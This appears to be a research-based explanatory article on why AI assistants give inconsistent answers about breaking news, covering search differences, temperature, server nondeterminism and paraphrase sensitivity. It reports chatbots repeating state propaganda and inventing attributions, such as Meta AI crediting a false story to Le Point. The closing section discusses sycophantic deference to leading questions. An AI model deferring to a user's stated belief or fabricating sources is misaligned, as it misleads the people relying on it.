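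NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) adds a comparison with ordinary web search. NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. They chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to the six most used chatbots in the United States.

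On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise about the monastery. NPR also counted how often each tool failed to challenge a falsehood at all, and the chatbots failed less often than the first page of results from four search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives while Bing's failed on most, so two people who typed the same question into Google and Bing could easily have read opposite accounts. They might also have seen no summary, since Google showed none for three questions and Bing showed none for more than half.

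Google disputed the method, arguing that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context. Some answers were hard to classify. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Its answer added in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so two people could believe different things depending on how much of the answer they read.

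NPR's test compares products with each other and with search. It also compares neutral with leading questions, but as with the ferry, a leading question is a slightly different question. NPR does not describe asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly, so its results don't show how often chatbots contradict themselves.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he usually gets a better answer by asking a chatbot to take a second look at the evidence and sources. His advice comes from experience rather than from the test. Such a request may lead the chatbot to consult new pages, unlike asking "are you sure?"

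### How search makes answers differ

The retrieval errors in Suzgun and colleagues' study took two forms. In 38.8% of all errors, the assistant found nothing sufficiently relevant. In another 32.7%, it found a page on the right topic with different details and answered faithfully from it. For example, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but models answered from English-language maritime reports that give 10–12%.

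An answer of this kind has a real source, so a reader who follows the link will find the figure there. A breaking event produces many such pages. A report from 11:00 that mentions no deaths and a report from 15:30 that mentions two may both have been accurate when they appeared. Which one the assistant uses depends partly on when its search index, the stored copy of the web that a search engine consults, last updated its copy of each page. Suzgun and colleagues ran all six assistants at the same time to keep indexing conditions comparable. Ordinary users ask at different times, so the index may have changed between their questions.

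Companies also change search results after complaints. When NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped generating summaries for them, and Google said it had already updated its responses to some queries. Anyone who repeated the test in September would probably have got different results, even though the monastery's story had not changed.

Other differences persist from day to day. Grok 4 attributed its answers to BBC articles 28.5% of the time, GPT-5 0.2% of the time, and Claude and GPT-4o mini never. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, and companies that respect the restriction will cite it less, so Grok's higher rate need not mean that it searches better. Still, people who choose different assistants are reading answers based on different reporting.

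Assistants' answers about a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president show how much this can matter. ChatGPT told NPR's researchers that the reported number of signatures appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. NewsGuard found that Copilot, when asked about the petition, cited an article claiming eight million signatures. The French government's foreign interference watchdog had linked the article's site to employees of Chinese state media.

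The language of a question also affects which sources assistants cite. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, though Suzgun and colleagues sent all their queries from US servers, which may have exaggerated the effect. All four companies' assistants also made similar wrong substitutions in Hindi, so a Hindi speaker who checked one chatbot against another could have found that they agreed and wrongly concluded that the figure was right. NPR also reports on a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favourably when asked questions in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

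According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack, who also studied the requests to Grok, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This is usually the case in the first hours after an attack or an accident. In NPR's own data, state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded.

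Answers can differ even when the search returns the same pages. In 8.2% of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified, the assistant had the evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was 21.2%. Measuring how much disagreement comes from the search and how much from the model requires holding one of them constant.

### Freezing the pages

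In the ferry example, a researcher could run the assistant's search at 11:00, save the pages it returns, and give the model the same question and pages a hundred times. Any disagreement among the answers would have to come from the model and the way it generates text. The researcher would then keep the question and settings the same and change only the pages, using the results of other searches made at 11:00.

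Suppose seven out of ten searches return only accurate pages, and the chatbot then answers "three dead" 5% of the time and "no deaths" otherwise. The other three searches also return a report of last year's accident, which raises the share of "three dead" answers to 80%. Overall, 27.5% of users read "three dead", and two users chosen at random get opposite answers about 40% of the time. If each pair of users shared the same pages, they would get opposite answers about 16% of the time. Differences in search results therefore account for the other 24 percentage points, so a company that wanted to reduce the disagreement would do best to start with the search.

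All of this disagreement is noise, because nothing relevant changed at 11:00. The researcher next uses pages saved at 16:00, after the harbour authority has announced two deaths. If the answer is now "two dead", the change looks warranted. To check, the researcher can remove every mention of the announcement from the 16:00 pages and ask again. If the answer goes back to "no deaths", the announcement caused the change, but if it is still "two dead", something else did.

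Suzgun and colleagues partly ran this test on live events by switching web search off. Because this removed the pages altogether, it could not show how much answers differ when two searches return different pages. Gupta and colleagues traced where repeated runs diverged, but only for questions about product documentation.

Vasilyev could not have kept the pages the same, because the company controls the search in a consumer chat interface. An outside researcher can switch off search in a developer interface and paste in saved pages, although that tests the model without the rest of the product. This is easier for the companies, which can save the pages used for a real answer and run the same question on them again.

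## Why do identical questions get different answers, and does temperature zero stop it?

If two people type the same words and the assistant's search returns the same pages, most of the remaining differences between their answers come from sampling. Temperature sets how random the sampling is. Lowering it makes answers agree more often, but they may agree on something false, and even a temperature of zero does not make them identical.

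### What temperature does to a verdict

At each step, a language model gives a score to every token that could come next. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper about getting more consistent output from models in industry, gives the standard formula for turning these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and pᵢ is the probability that the software picks token i. The exponential function, exp, turns every score into a positive number. The sum below the line runs over all the possible tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1, the formula uses the scores as they are. A lower temperature widens the gaps between them, which makes the leading token more likely, and a higher temperature narrows them. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token every time,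 which is called greedy decoding.

Developers can also limit which tokens can be drawn with a setting called top-p. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to p, and discards the rest. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, gives the example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If top-p is 0.5, the model can pick the first or the second but not the third. Firebase's default of 0.95 removes only unlikely tokens, so answers can still vary when the model assigns substantial probability to more than one verdict.

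Suppose an assistant has to call a fabricated video "fabricated" or "real", and the verdict depends on one token. At T = 1 the model gives "real" a probability of 0.34, which matches the share of Grok's replies that confirmed damage to an airport before the Community Note appeared. The odds of the false verdict are then 0.34 to 0.66, or about 0.515. With only two outcomes, a temperature of T raises these odds to the power 1/T. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the odds to 0.265, which is a probability of about 21%.

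The table also shows what happens if the model starts out slightly in favour of the false verdict.

| Temperature | Users who read "real", if it starts at 34% | Chance that two of them get opposite verdicts | Users who read "real", if it starts at 55% | Chance that two of them get opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 45% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 33% | 60% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 3.5% | 7% | 73% | 39% |
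| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature reduces disagreement in both cases, until everyone receives the model's most probable answer. The false verdict disappears in the first case, where that answer is true, but reaches everyone in the second, where it is false.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always minimize the total number of false answers. Suppose a thousand people each ask ten questions like these, and at T = 1 the model gives the false verdict 34% of the time on seven of them and 55% of the time on the other three. About 4,030 of the 10,000 answers are then false. At T = 0, 3,000 are false, all on the same three questions. At T = 0.2, about 2,440 are false, fewer than at zero, because the model makes nearly no errors on the seven questions and about a quarter of the people still get the right answer on each of the other three.

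If searches return different pages, temperature zero can make matters slightly worse. In the earlier ferry example, the chatbot answered "three dead" 5% of the time after 70% of searches, and 80% of the time after the other 30%. If each verdict were a single draw, temperature zero would turn the 5% into 0% and the 80% into 100%. The share of users who read "three dead" would rise from 27.5% to 30%, and the chance that two users get opposite answers from about 40% to 42%.

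Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the software samples every token of it. Temperature then affects the verdict only indirectly, by changing which line of reasoning the model follows. Greedy decoding may not produce the verdict that sampling would produce most often. Suppose a reply can open in three ways. The first has probability 0.4 and always leads to "real", while the other two have probability 0.3 each and always lead to "fabricated". Sampling at T = 1 gives "fabricated" to 60% of users, but greedy decoding gives everyone "real" because it always takes the first opening.

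### Temperature and accuracy in tests

Whether a low temperature reduces errors therefore depends on how often the model's most likely answer is right. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) appears to show a large benefit. It reports that accuracy fell as temperature rose for every model and dataset in the study. Small Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while larger models such as GPT-4o mini lost less.

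But the researchers ran this test only on questions that each model had already answered correctly, asking each question ten times. This choice of questions explains part of the fall, since accuracy on a question the model has just got right can hardly improve. The test left out questions a model had got wrong, such as one where the false verdict starts at 55%. On a question like that, a higher temperature gives more people the right answer.

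Tests without this selection have found much smaller effects. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared T = 0 with T = 1 for four open models on all 1,094 of its questions, keeping the other settings fixed. The share of questions a model answered completely changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, answered 16.0% of the questions completely at T = 1 and 15.8% at T = 0. These averages do not show whether individual questions got the same answer at both settings, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

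In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), models answered from a supplied text, and most scores also changed by 0.02 or less between temperature 0 and temperature 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, a small model, whose score on one dataset dropped from 0.60 to 0.47.

The largest of these experiments resembles what an assistant does after a search. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) gave 35 open-weight models sets of documents and asked questions about them. Roig, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, had generated the documents from a database of made-up facts, so the right answers were known. Some questions were about people or things the documents didn't mention, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Asking for the ferry's death toll before anyone has published one is a similar test.

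Each model answered the questions in eight runs at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1). Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. For questions the documents didn't answer, a higher temperature did best in 53% of combinations. Roig concludes that setting temperature to zero can increase fabrication for most models.

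That conclusion is too strong, because the count compares temperature zero with three other temperatures. If temperature made no difference, zero would be best about a quarter of the time, but it was best in 47% of combinations. The count is still good evidence against a rule that zero is always best.

A given model's overall accuracy rarely differed by more than 3 percentage points between its best and worst temperatures, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70. Even at its best temperature, the median model fabricated an answer to about one in four of the unanswerable questions.

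When the documents were long, some models fell into endless repetition more often at temperature zero, up to 48 times as often as at T = 1. The effect was negligible with the shortest documents, but an assistant that reads many news pages before answering may be working with a long input.

On this evidence, lowering the temperature would probably affect who receives false answers more than how many false answers there are. *Toward Epistemic Stability* does not treat temperature as a way to reduce fabrication, because making answers more repeatable cannot correct missing or outdated knowledge.

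### Which products still have the setting

Developers can no longer set the temperature of several leading models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells them to omit temperature and top-p from requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. For the slightly older GPT-6 family, *Using GPT-6* allows a temperature setting only when reasoning is off. Developers can turn reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

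Anthropic has made a similar change. Its Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 models return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything other than the default. According to LiteLLM, whose software gives developers a common interface to many companies' models, Claude Fable 5.1 does the same.

Two of Google's models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore the temperature setting without returning an error, according to a blog post by the software developer Vincent Schmalbach about Google's migration guide. A newsroom that had set its chatbot's temperature to zero for consistency could switch to one of these models and not notice that the setting had stopped working.

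The companies can presumably still change the temperature inside their own systems, but outsiders who build on these models can no longer do so. Those who want to set it themselves can run an open-weight model on their own servers. This helps explain why so much research on temperature uses open-weight models, and why its results may not carry over exactly to ChatGPT or Claude.

### Why temperature zero still varies

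Greedy decoding often produces different text from the same input, even though it involves no random draw. Google Cloud's *Experiment with parameter values*, written for the Gemini 1.5 models, describes responses at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic" and warns that they can still vary slightly. The engineer Horace He explained the main cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

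The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the result, 1,004, to 1,000. Adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. But if it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they have the same problem on a smaller scale. In a test by He, a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and produced 102 different totals.

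A common explanation was that a graphics chip (GPU) runs many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, calls this explanation incomplete. In one test, a GPU repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and produced exactly the same result each time. The calculations that produce a language model's next token do not normally use the kind of addition in which finishing order matters.

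The order of the additions depends on how many other people are using the server. To save time, a server processes several requests together in a batch, which is larger when the server is busier. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can work through a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a long sum into pieces, give these to different cores and then add up the partial results. One person's answer can therefore change because other people were asking questions at the same moment, even though no information passes between their questions.

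The numerical differences are tiny and usually have no effect under greedy decoding. They matter when two tokens have almost the same score, because a rounding error can then decide which one ranks first. If two runs pick different tokens, each continues from a different text, and their answers can diverge further.

He measured the result by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. Two completions picked at random would therefore differ at least 92% of the time.

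All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date of 11 May 1918. For his birthplace, 992 then gave "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are true and give readers the same basic fact. The comparison did not cover facts later in the texts, where most of the divergence must have occurred.

Roig's data suggest that answers at temperature zero can vary in more than wording. The model Qwen3-235B-A22B ran at T = 0 on two servers with the same type of hardware, and it fabricated answers to 24.0% of the unanswerable questions on one and 21.6% on the other. Some responses must have changed from an invented answer to none, or the reverse. Roig treats the gap as run-to-run noise. Batch effects are a plausible cause, but the experiment did not isolate them, and differences in software can also change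 results. Roig suspected that a difference between two versions of the serving program explained an odd result for another model.

Like batch size, prompt caching can cause such differences. A server that caches prompts saves its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that reusing saved calculations could change the answer even when the researchers sent every request alone, so that no other users could affect the batch. When the server has already stored some of the tokens, it computes fewer at once, which again changes the order of the additions.

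This matters for assistants because a company's system prompt can be long and identical for many users, so it is an obvious thing to cache. The model might then use stored calculations for that prompt when answering one person and redo them when answering the next.

### Making the text identical, and what it costs

He rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With the new code, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the ordinary software.

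Developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with the two faster of three versions, with individual tests ranging from about 24% to 55%. He used different workloads, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. The developers also switched off one form of prompt caching for the speed tests, so the figures leave out any time it would normally save a busy assistant. LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and for making experiments reproducible.

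Deterministic output can also slow the service for people who did not ask for identical answers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request that needs deterministic output joins a batch of ordinary ones, the whole batch has to use the slower code. In the paper's example, the server's output fell by 56%. The paper proposes a more selective method, and suggests that the slowdown may be why companies seldom use deterministic output for ordinary services.

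That overhead is probably temporary. *CoRun* (2026) shows that the server does not have to replace all of its code if it pads each batch to control its shape. This method produced 15% to 324% more deterministic text than the approach based on He's. It works best when many people are using the server and all of them need deterministic answers, which is roughly true of a public assistant.

A burst of questions about one event can change the load on a server, which might alter the batch sizes and therefore some of the answers. It is unclear how often this would change a verdict. A large service handles many unrelated requests at the same time, which would dilute the effect. If the assistant samples at an ordinary temperature, the random draw will usually produce far more variation than rounding does. The contradictory replies about the airport can be explained without batch effects.

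SGLang's deterministic mode can produce the same text from the same input at any temperature, not just zero, if the developer fixes the seed, the starting value that determines a program's random draws. Without deterministic software, a fixed seed is less reliable because it controls the random draws but not the rounding. Google Cloud promises only that a model with a fixed seed "makes a best effort" to repeat its response.

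If an assistant used the same seed for everyone, all users would in effect share one random draw. For the video that the model labels real with a probability of 0.34, about 340 out of a thousand people would read the false verdict if each answer were drawn separately. With a shared seed and identical inputs, there would be a 34% chance that all thousand read it and a 66% chance that nobody did. The expected number of false answers is the same in both cases.

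Identical inputs are a strict condition, though, because a reworded question or a different set of search results changes the input.

### Causes that no sampling setting removes

People who type the same words may be using different models, because a product's name does not always identify a single model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, the name "gpt-5.6" in the company's developer interface is an alias that sends requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. The same generation includes two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. If the company pointed an alias at a different model, a fact-checking bot that used the alias could change its answers even though nobody had edited the bot.

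The same model can also use different amounts of reasoning. GPT-5.6 has six levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max", and a separate "pro" mode that does more work before returning an answer. If a product routes some questions to a quick setting and others to a slow one, or gives paying customers more effort, two people may get different answers to the same question. Greedy decoding would make answers more consistent within each setting, but they could still differ between settings.

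Answers can also differ because an assistant remembers different things about each user, and those memories can be wrong. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants notice when a stored fact about a user is no longer true. In one example, a user who once mentioned living in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland, and the assistant has to infer that the user has moved.

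The test contained 400 such conflicts, with three questions about each. One question was directly about the old fact, one was worded as if the old fact were still true, and one was an ordinary request for which the new fact mattered. The best system answered only 55.2% correctly. The systems often found the newer information but did not use it.

Chao and colleagues did not compare answers between users, but their results suggest that memory could lead a chatbot to give neighbours different answers during a local emergency. Two people in Portland might ask whether the evacuation order covers their area. If the assistant has an outdated memory that one of them lives in Seattle, it may search for the wrong city and tell that person that there is no order. Lowering the temperature would only make the mistake more consistent, because that memory would still be part of the input.

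Companies also test new versions on some users before releasing them to everyone. Suppose 10% of an assistant's users have the new version and the rest have the old one. Both run at temperature zero on fully deterministic software, so each always gives the same answer to the same question, but the old version calls the airport video fabricated and the new one calls it real. Two users picked at random would get opposite verdicts 18% of the time.

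Vasilyev may have observed something like this with Claude Sonnet 5, which gave two different training dates at different times on the same day.

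## Do answers survive rewording?

Even if a company removed every cause of run-to-run variation, its assistant would still give people different answers, because people asking about the same event rarely type the same words. Each wording can consistently produce a different answer, as in the ferry example.

Variation across paraphrases can also affect some people more than others. Unlike mistakes that come from sampling, which affect users at random, mistakes that come from wording repeatedly affect people who phrase things in a certain way. *Same Question, Different Answers* notes that phrasing varies with language proficiency, cultural background and dialect.

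### Are the two questions really the same?

Researchers were measuring whether rewording a prompt changes a language model's answer before chatbots were widely used. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, introduced ParaRel, a collection of 328 fill-in-the-gap sentences that express 38 kinds of fact in different wordings. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022), which uses the same approach, gives "[X] was born in [Y]" and "[X] is originally from [Y]" as an example of two wordings for the same kind of fact. A model's consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that produce the same answer. Elazar and colleagues found that consistency was poor in every model they tested, though it varied a lot between kinds of fact.

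The example also shows why such tests are hard to build. Someone who was born in Hamburg and grew up in Munich might well be "originally from" Munich, so a model that gives two answers could be right both times.

*Same Question, Different Answers* took more care over the rewording. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite each test question several times, with a hint such as to reorder the clauses or use a casual tone. They discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether the two versions asked for exactly the same information, and a separate model checked that each one implied the other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92–98% of them, depending on the set of questions.

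The researchers put the questions to 13 models, using greedy decoding so that random sampling would not affect the results. Two of the four question sets, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, test factual knowledge. SimpleQA has short questions, and TruthfulQA has questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. The other two sets, GSM8K and MATH-500, test mathematics. On the factual sets, four language models labelled each answer as right, wrong or not attempted, and the researchers accepted a label only if at least three of them agreed.

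### How accuracy can stay flat while answers flip

Suppose people ask two questions about the ferry, each in five wordings. The true answers are that nobody has died and that the harbour is open.

| Wording of the question about deaths | Answer about deaths | Answer about the harbour, in a matching wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Did anyone die?" (original) | No deaths (right) | Closed (wrong) |
| "Were there fatalities?" | Three dead (wrong) | Open (right) |
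| "Was anyone killed?" | No deaths (right) | Closed (wrong) |
| "Has anyone lost their life?" | Three dead (wrong) | Open (right) |
| "Are there any deaths?" | Three dead (wrong) | Open (right) |

Accuracy is 50% in every row, so a tester who compared only the averages would conclude that wording made no difference. *Same Question, Different Answers* uses several measures that look at each question separately:

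- The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the answer to the original wording differs from the most common answer across all the wordings. Here it is 100%.
- The flip rate takes only the questions that the model got right in their original wording, and counts how many have a most common answer that is not right. The deaths question flips, so this is also 100%. A matching rate covers changes in the other direction, such as the harbour question.
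- The share of conflicting sets counts the questions that received at least two different labels. Both did.
- The model is right on at least one wording for both questions and right on all wordings for neither. The researchers call the difference the reliability gap, and here it is as large as it can be.

If users choose among the five wordings at random, any two users have a 48% chance of reading opposite answers about the deaths. Real users probably favour some wordings. If 80% of people typed "Did anyone die?" and the rest divided evenly among the other four, only 15% would read "three dead".

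Real models did much better than this, but the pattern was similar. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. Yet the mismatch rate reached 23%, and up to about 47% of the sets contained conflicting labels.

Changes in individual answers can cancel out, leaving overall accuracy the same. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, got 16.9% of 385 TruthfulQA questions right in the original wording, and its most common answer was also right for 16.9%. The flip rates imply that 22 questions went from right to not right and 22 went the other way. About 45 more switched between a wrong answer and no answer, bringing the mismatch rate to 23%.

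Here are the TruthfulQA results for that model and four others. The last column gives the chance that two people who each pick a wording at random get answers with different labels.

| Model | Right on the original wording | Average over all wordings | Mismatch rate | Right on at least one wording | Right on all wordings | Chance that two people get different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
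| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 81.8% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 69.8% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 85.7% | 58.5% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 16.4% | 72.2% | 40.2% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 51.0% | 16.5% | 69.0% | 29.8% | 16% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.9% | 18.3% | 23.1% | 37.4% | 7.0% | 19% |

The labels hide some of the disagreement, because two different wrong answers both count as "wrong". Two wordings of a GSM8K maths problem had a 17% chance of getting differently labelled answers from Llama-3 8B, but a 29% chance of getting different numbers. The same applies to death tolls, because people who read "three dead" and "nine dead" have received conflicting information even if both figures are false.

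Imperfect rewordings may make the best models look less consistent than they are. When the researchers applied a stricter check, keeping only pairs of GSM8K questions that GPT-5 agreed meant the same thing, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell by about a third, from 3.1% to 2.0%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at about 13%.

Larger models were generally more stable. Reasoning before answering also helped on average. It lowered the mismatch rate of all six Qwen3 models on TruthfulQA but raised it for four of the six on SimpleQA, where these models rarely knew the answer. The smallest model's rate on SimpleQA rose from 9% to 28%. Reasoning may therefore do little to make answers more consistent when the model lacks the relevant facts, as it would on a breaking event if its search found nothing useful.

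None of the 13 models is among the newest. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest, predates the GPT-5 and GPT-6 series. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did test GPT-5 in *Hallucination-R1*. They trained a small model to write rewordings that keep the meaning but cause mistakes, and used only questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly in the original wording. On the SimpleQuestions set, GPT-5 got about 10% of these questions wrong after one rewording, and 26% wrong in at least one of five rewordings.

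If each rewording had an independent 10% chance of causing an error, about 41% of the questions would have failed at least once. The observed figure was lower, which suggests that the errors cluster on a minority of questions that are sensitive to rewording. Ordinary users don't choose their words to make a model fail, so their error rate would probably be lower. Some of the errors could also be run-to-run variation, which might have appeared if the researchers had sent the original question again.

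*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares the variation from rewording a prompt with the variation from repeating it. The researchers took 30 open-ended prompts, wrote four rewordings of each, and collected 20 responses to every version from 42 models. Average similarity was 0.82 between responses to the same wording and 0.78 between responses to different wordings, so rewording added only a little variation. But open-ended prompts have many good answers, and similarity scores don't reliably show whether answers contradict each other. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used multiple-choice questions, where a change of answer is clear, and found that models gave two or more different answers to 15–30% of questions across six wordings.

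### Different words find different pages

The models in *Same Question, Different Answers* worked without web search. When an assistant does search, rewording the question can affect the answer by changing both the pages the search returns and the question the model reads alongside them. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a paper from the bank Capital One and the University of Maryland, measures these effects separately.

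The researchers used five wordings of each question. For each wording, a program retrieved five passages from a fixed copy of Wikipedia and gave them to a small Llama model with greedy decoding. The researchers measured the overlap between two searches by dividing the number of passages both found by the number found by at least one. If two searches each find five passages and share three, they find seven different passages in total, so the overlap is 3/7, or 43%. Across the six sets of questions, the average overlap ranged from 27% to 52%.

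A language model then judged whether the answers to different wordings conveyed the same information. Agreement ranged from 48% to 78% when each wording triggered its own search. When the researchers gave every wording the same passages, agreement rose to between 68% and 89%. By that measure, differences in the search caused between a quarter and a half of the disagreement, depending on the questions. The rest remained even with identical evidence. As in the tests without search, rewording had little effect on average accuracy.

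### Reducing the effect of wording

*Same Question, Different Answers* tested a remedy that needs no training. A prompt tells the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to work out what the user wants, and then give a single answer. On part of SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points.

The same six models also gave a larger share of wrong answers, because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's share of right answers rose 3.1 points, while its share of wrong answers rose 28.7 points. GPT-4.1 did better, with increases of 2.4 points in right answers and 0.2 in wrong ones. GPT-4o declined more often and gave fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. Most of these models would do worse with the new prompt on a breaking event, where "unconfirmed" is often the best answer. The experiment measured only accuracy,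 so it does not show whether people who word a question differently would get matching answers more often.

Training has produced larger gains. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-8B on difficult rewordings of questions from SimpleQuestions, then tested it on up to eight wordings per question.

| Questions | Right on all wordings, before and after | Average over wordings, before and after | Right on at least one wording, before and after |
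|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 6.1% → 16.9% | 21.2% → 26.4% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| PopQA | 3.8% → 8.1% | 14.3% → 17.0% | 24.3% → 23.0% |

The share of questions the model got right in every wording more than doubled, while the share it got right at least once fell slightly. The model seems to have become more consistent on facts it already had, rather than to have learned many new ones. PopQA was not in the training data, so the improvement carried over to other questions. It also carried over to rewordings written by other models. Even so, of the questions in SimpleQuestions that the trained model got right in at least one wording, it got fewer than half right in every wording.

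The Capital One and Maryland team rewarded agreement directly. During training, the model answered six wordings of each question four times each. An answer earned a higher reward when it shared more words with the answers to the other wordings and, for short factual questions, when it matched the known answer. Agreement rose on all six question sets. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, agreement rose from 78% to 91%, and exact matches with the correct answer from 56% to 77%.

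For two sets of questions with longer answers, the researchers rewarded the model only for agreement and penalised it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Agreement rose from 63% to 73% on the first set and from 53% to 59% on the second. Accuracy rose by four points on the first set and fell by two on the second.

Rewarding a model for consistent answers risks teaching it to ignore the question. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this failure in a model that answers yes-or-no questions about medical images. When the researchers trained it for consistency alone, it answered "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. They had to add a training term that rewarded correct answers.

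Some consistency scores do not detect a model that is consistently wrong. *RoParQ* (2025) bases its score on how much a model's accuracy varies across three wordings of a question, so a model that is wrong on all three scores the same as one that is right on all three. Researchers therefore have to report accuracy alongside such a score. Breaking news is harder to train for, because developers cannot reward a model for giving the correct death toll of an accident that has not happened yet. They can only train a general habit of ignoring irrelevant wording, which may not extend to new events.

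### Questions that lean one way

People who ask about a disputed video often reveal what they believe. "Is this video real?" and "This is obviously fake, isn't it?" concern the same fact, but the second also shows which answer the person expects. If the assistant gives the two questions different verdicts, part of the difference may be deference to the asker, often called sycophancy.

The reply to a leading question may reasonably differ from the reply to a neutral one, because someone who has stated a false belief needs a correction. The verdict on the video should still be the same. Tests with false premises, such as those Suzgun and colleagues ran on the day's news, measure whether an assistant supplies that correction.

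The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the EBU and BBC study, lists undue sensitivity to wording as a separate type of failure. In one of its examples, the Canadian broadcaster Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and ChatGPT replied that the trade war mainly targeted Canada and Mexico. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity the same question, it replied that the main target was the European Union. The text that the broadcasters placed before the question seems to have revealed where the user was from.

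Those two answers came from different products, so the user's nationality may not explain the whole difference. The Dutch broadcaster NOS also found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity seemed to adopt the slant of a question such as "Is climate change getting better?" The toolkit calls its examples only suggestive because the study did not focus on leading questions, and it does not report how often the chatbots did this.

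Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, give a hypothetical example of how a test could tell deference from chance. A model is asked repeatedly which company developed the first commercial microprocessor, with and without the opening "I've always been a loyal AMD user". A model that lacks the answer will name various companies either way, while one that defers to the user will give the correct answer, Intel, every time without the opening and AMD every time with it. Asking each version only once could not distinguish them, because either model might answer "Intel" and then "AMD".

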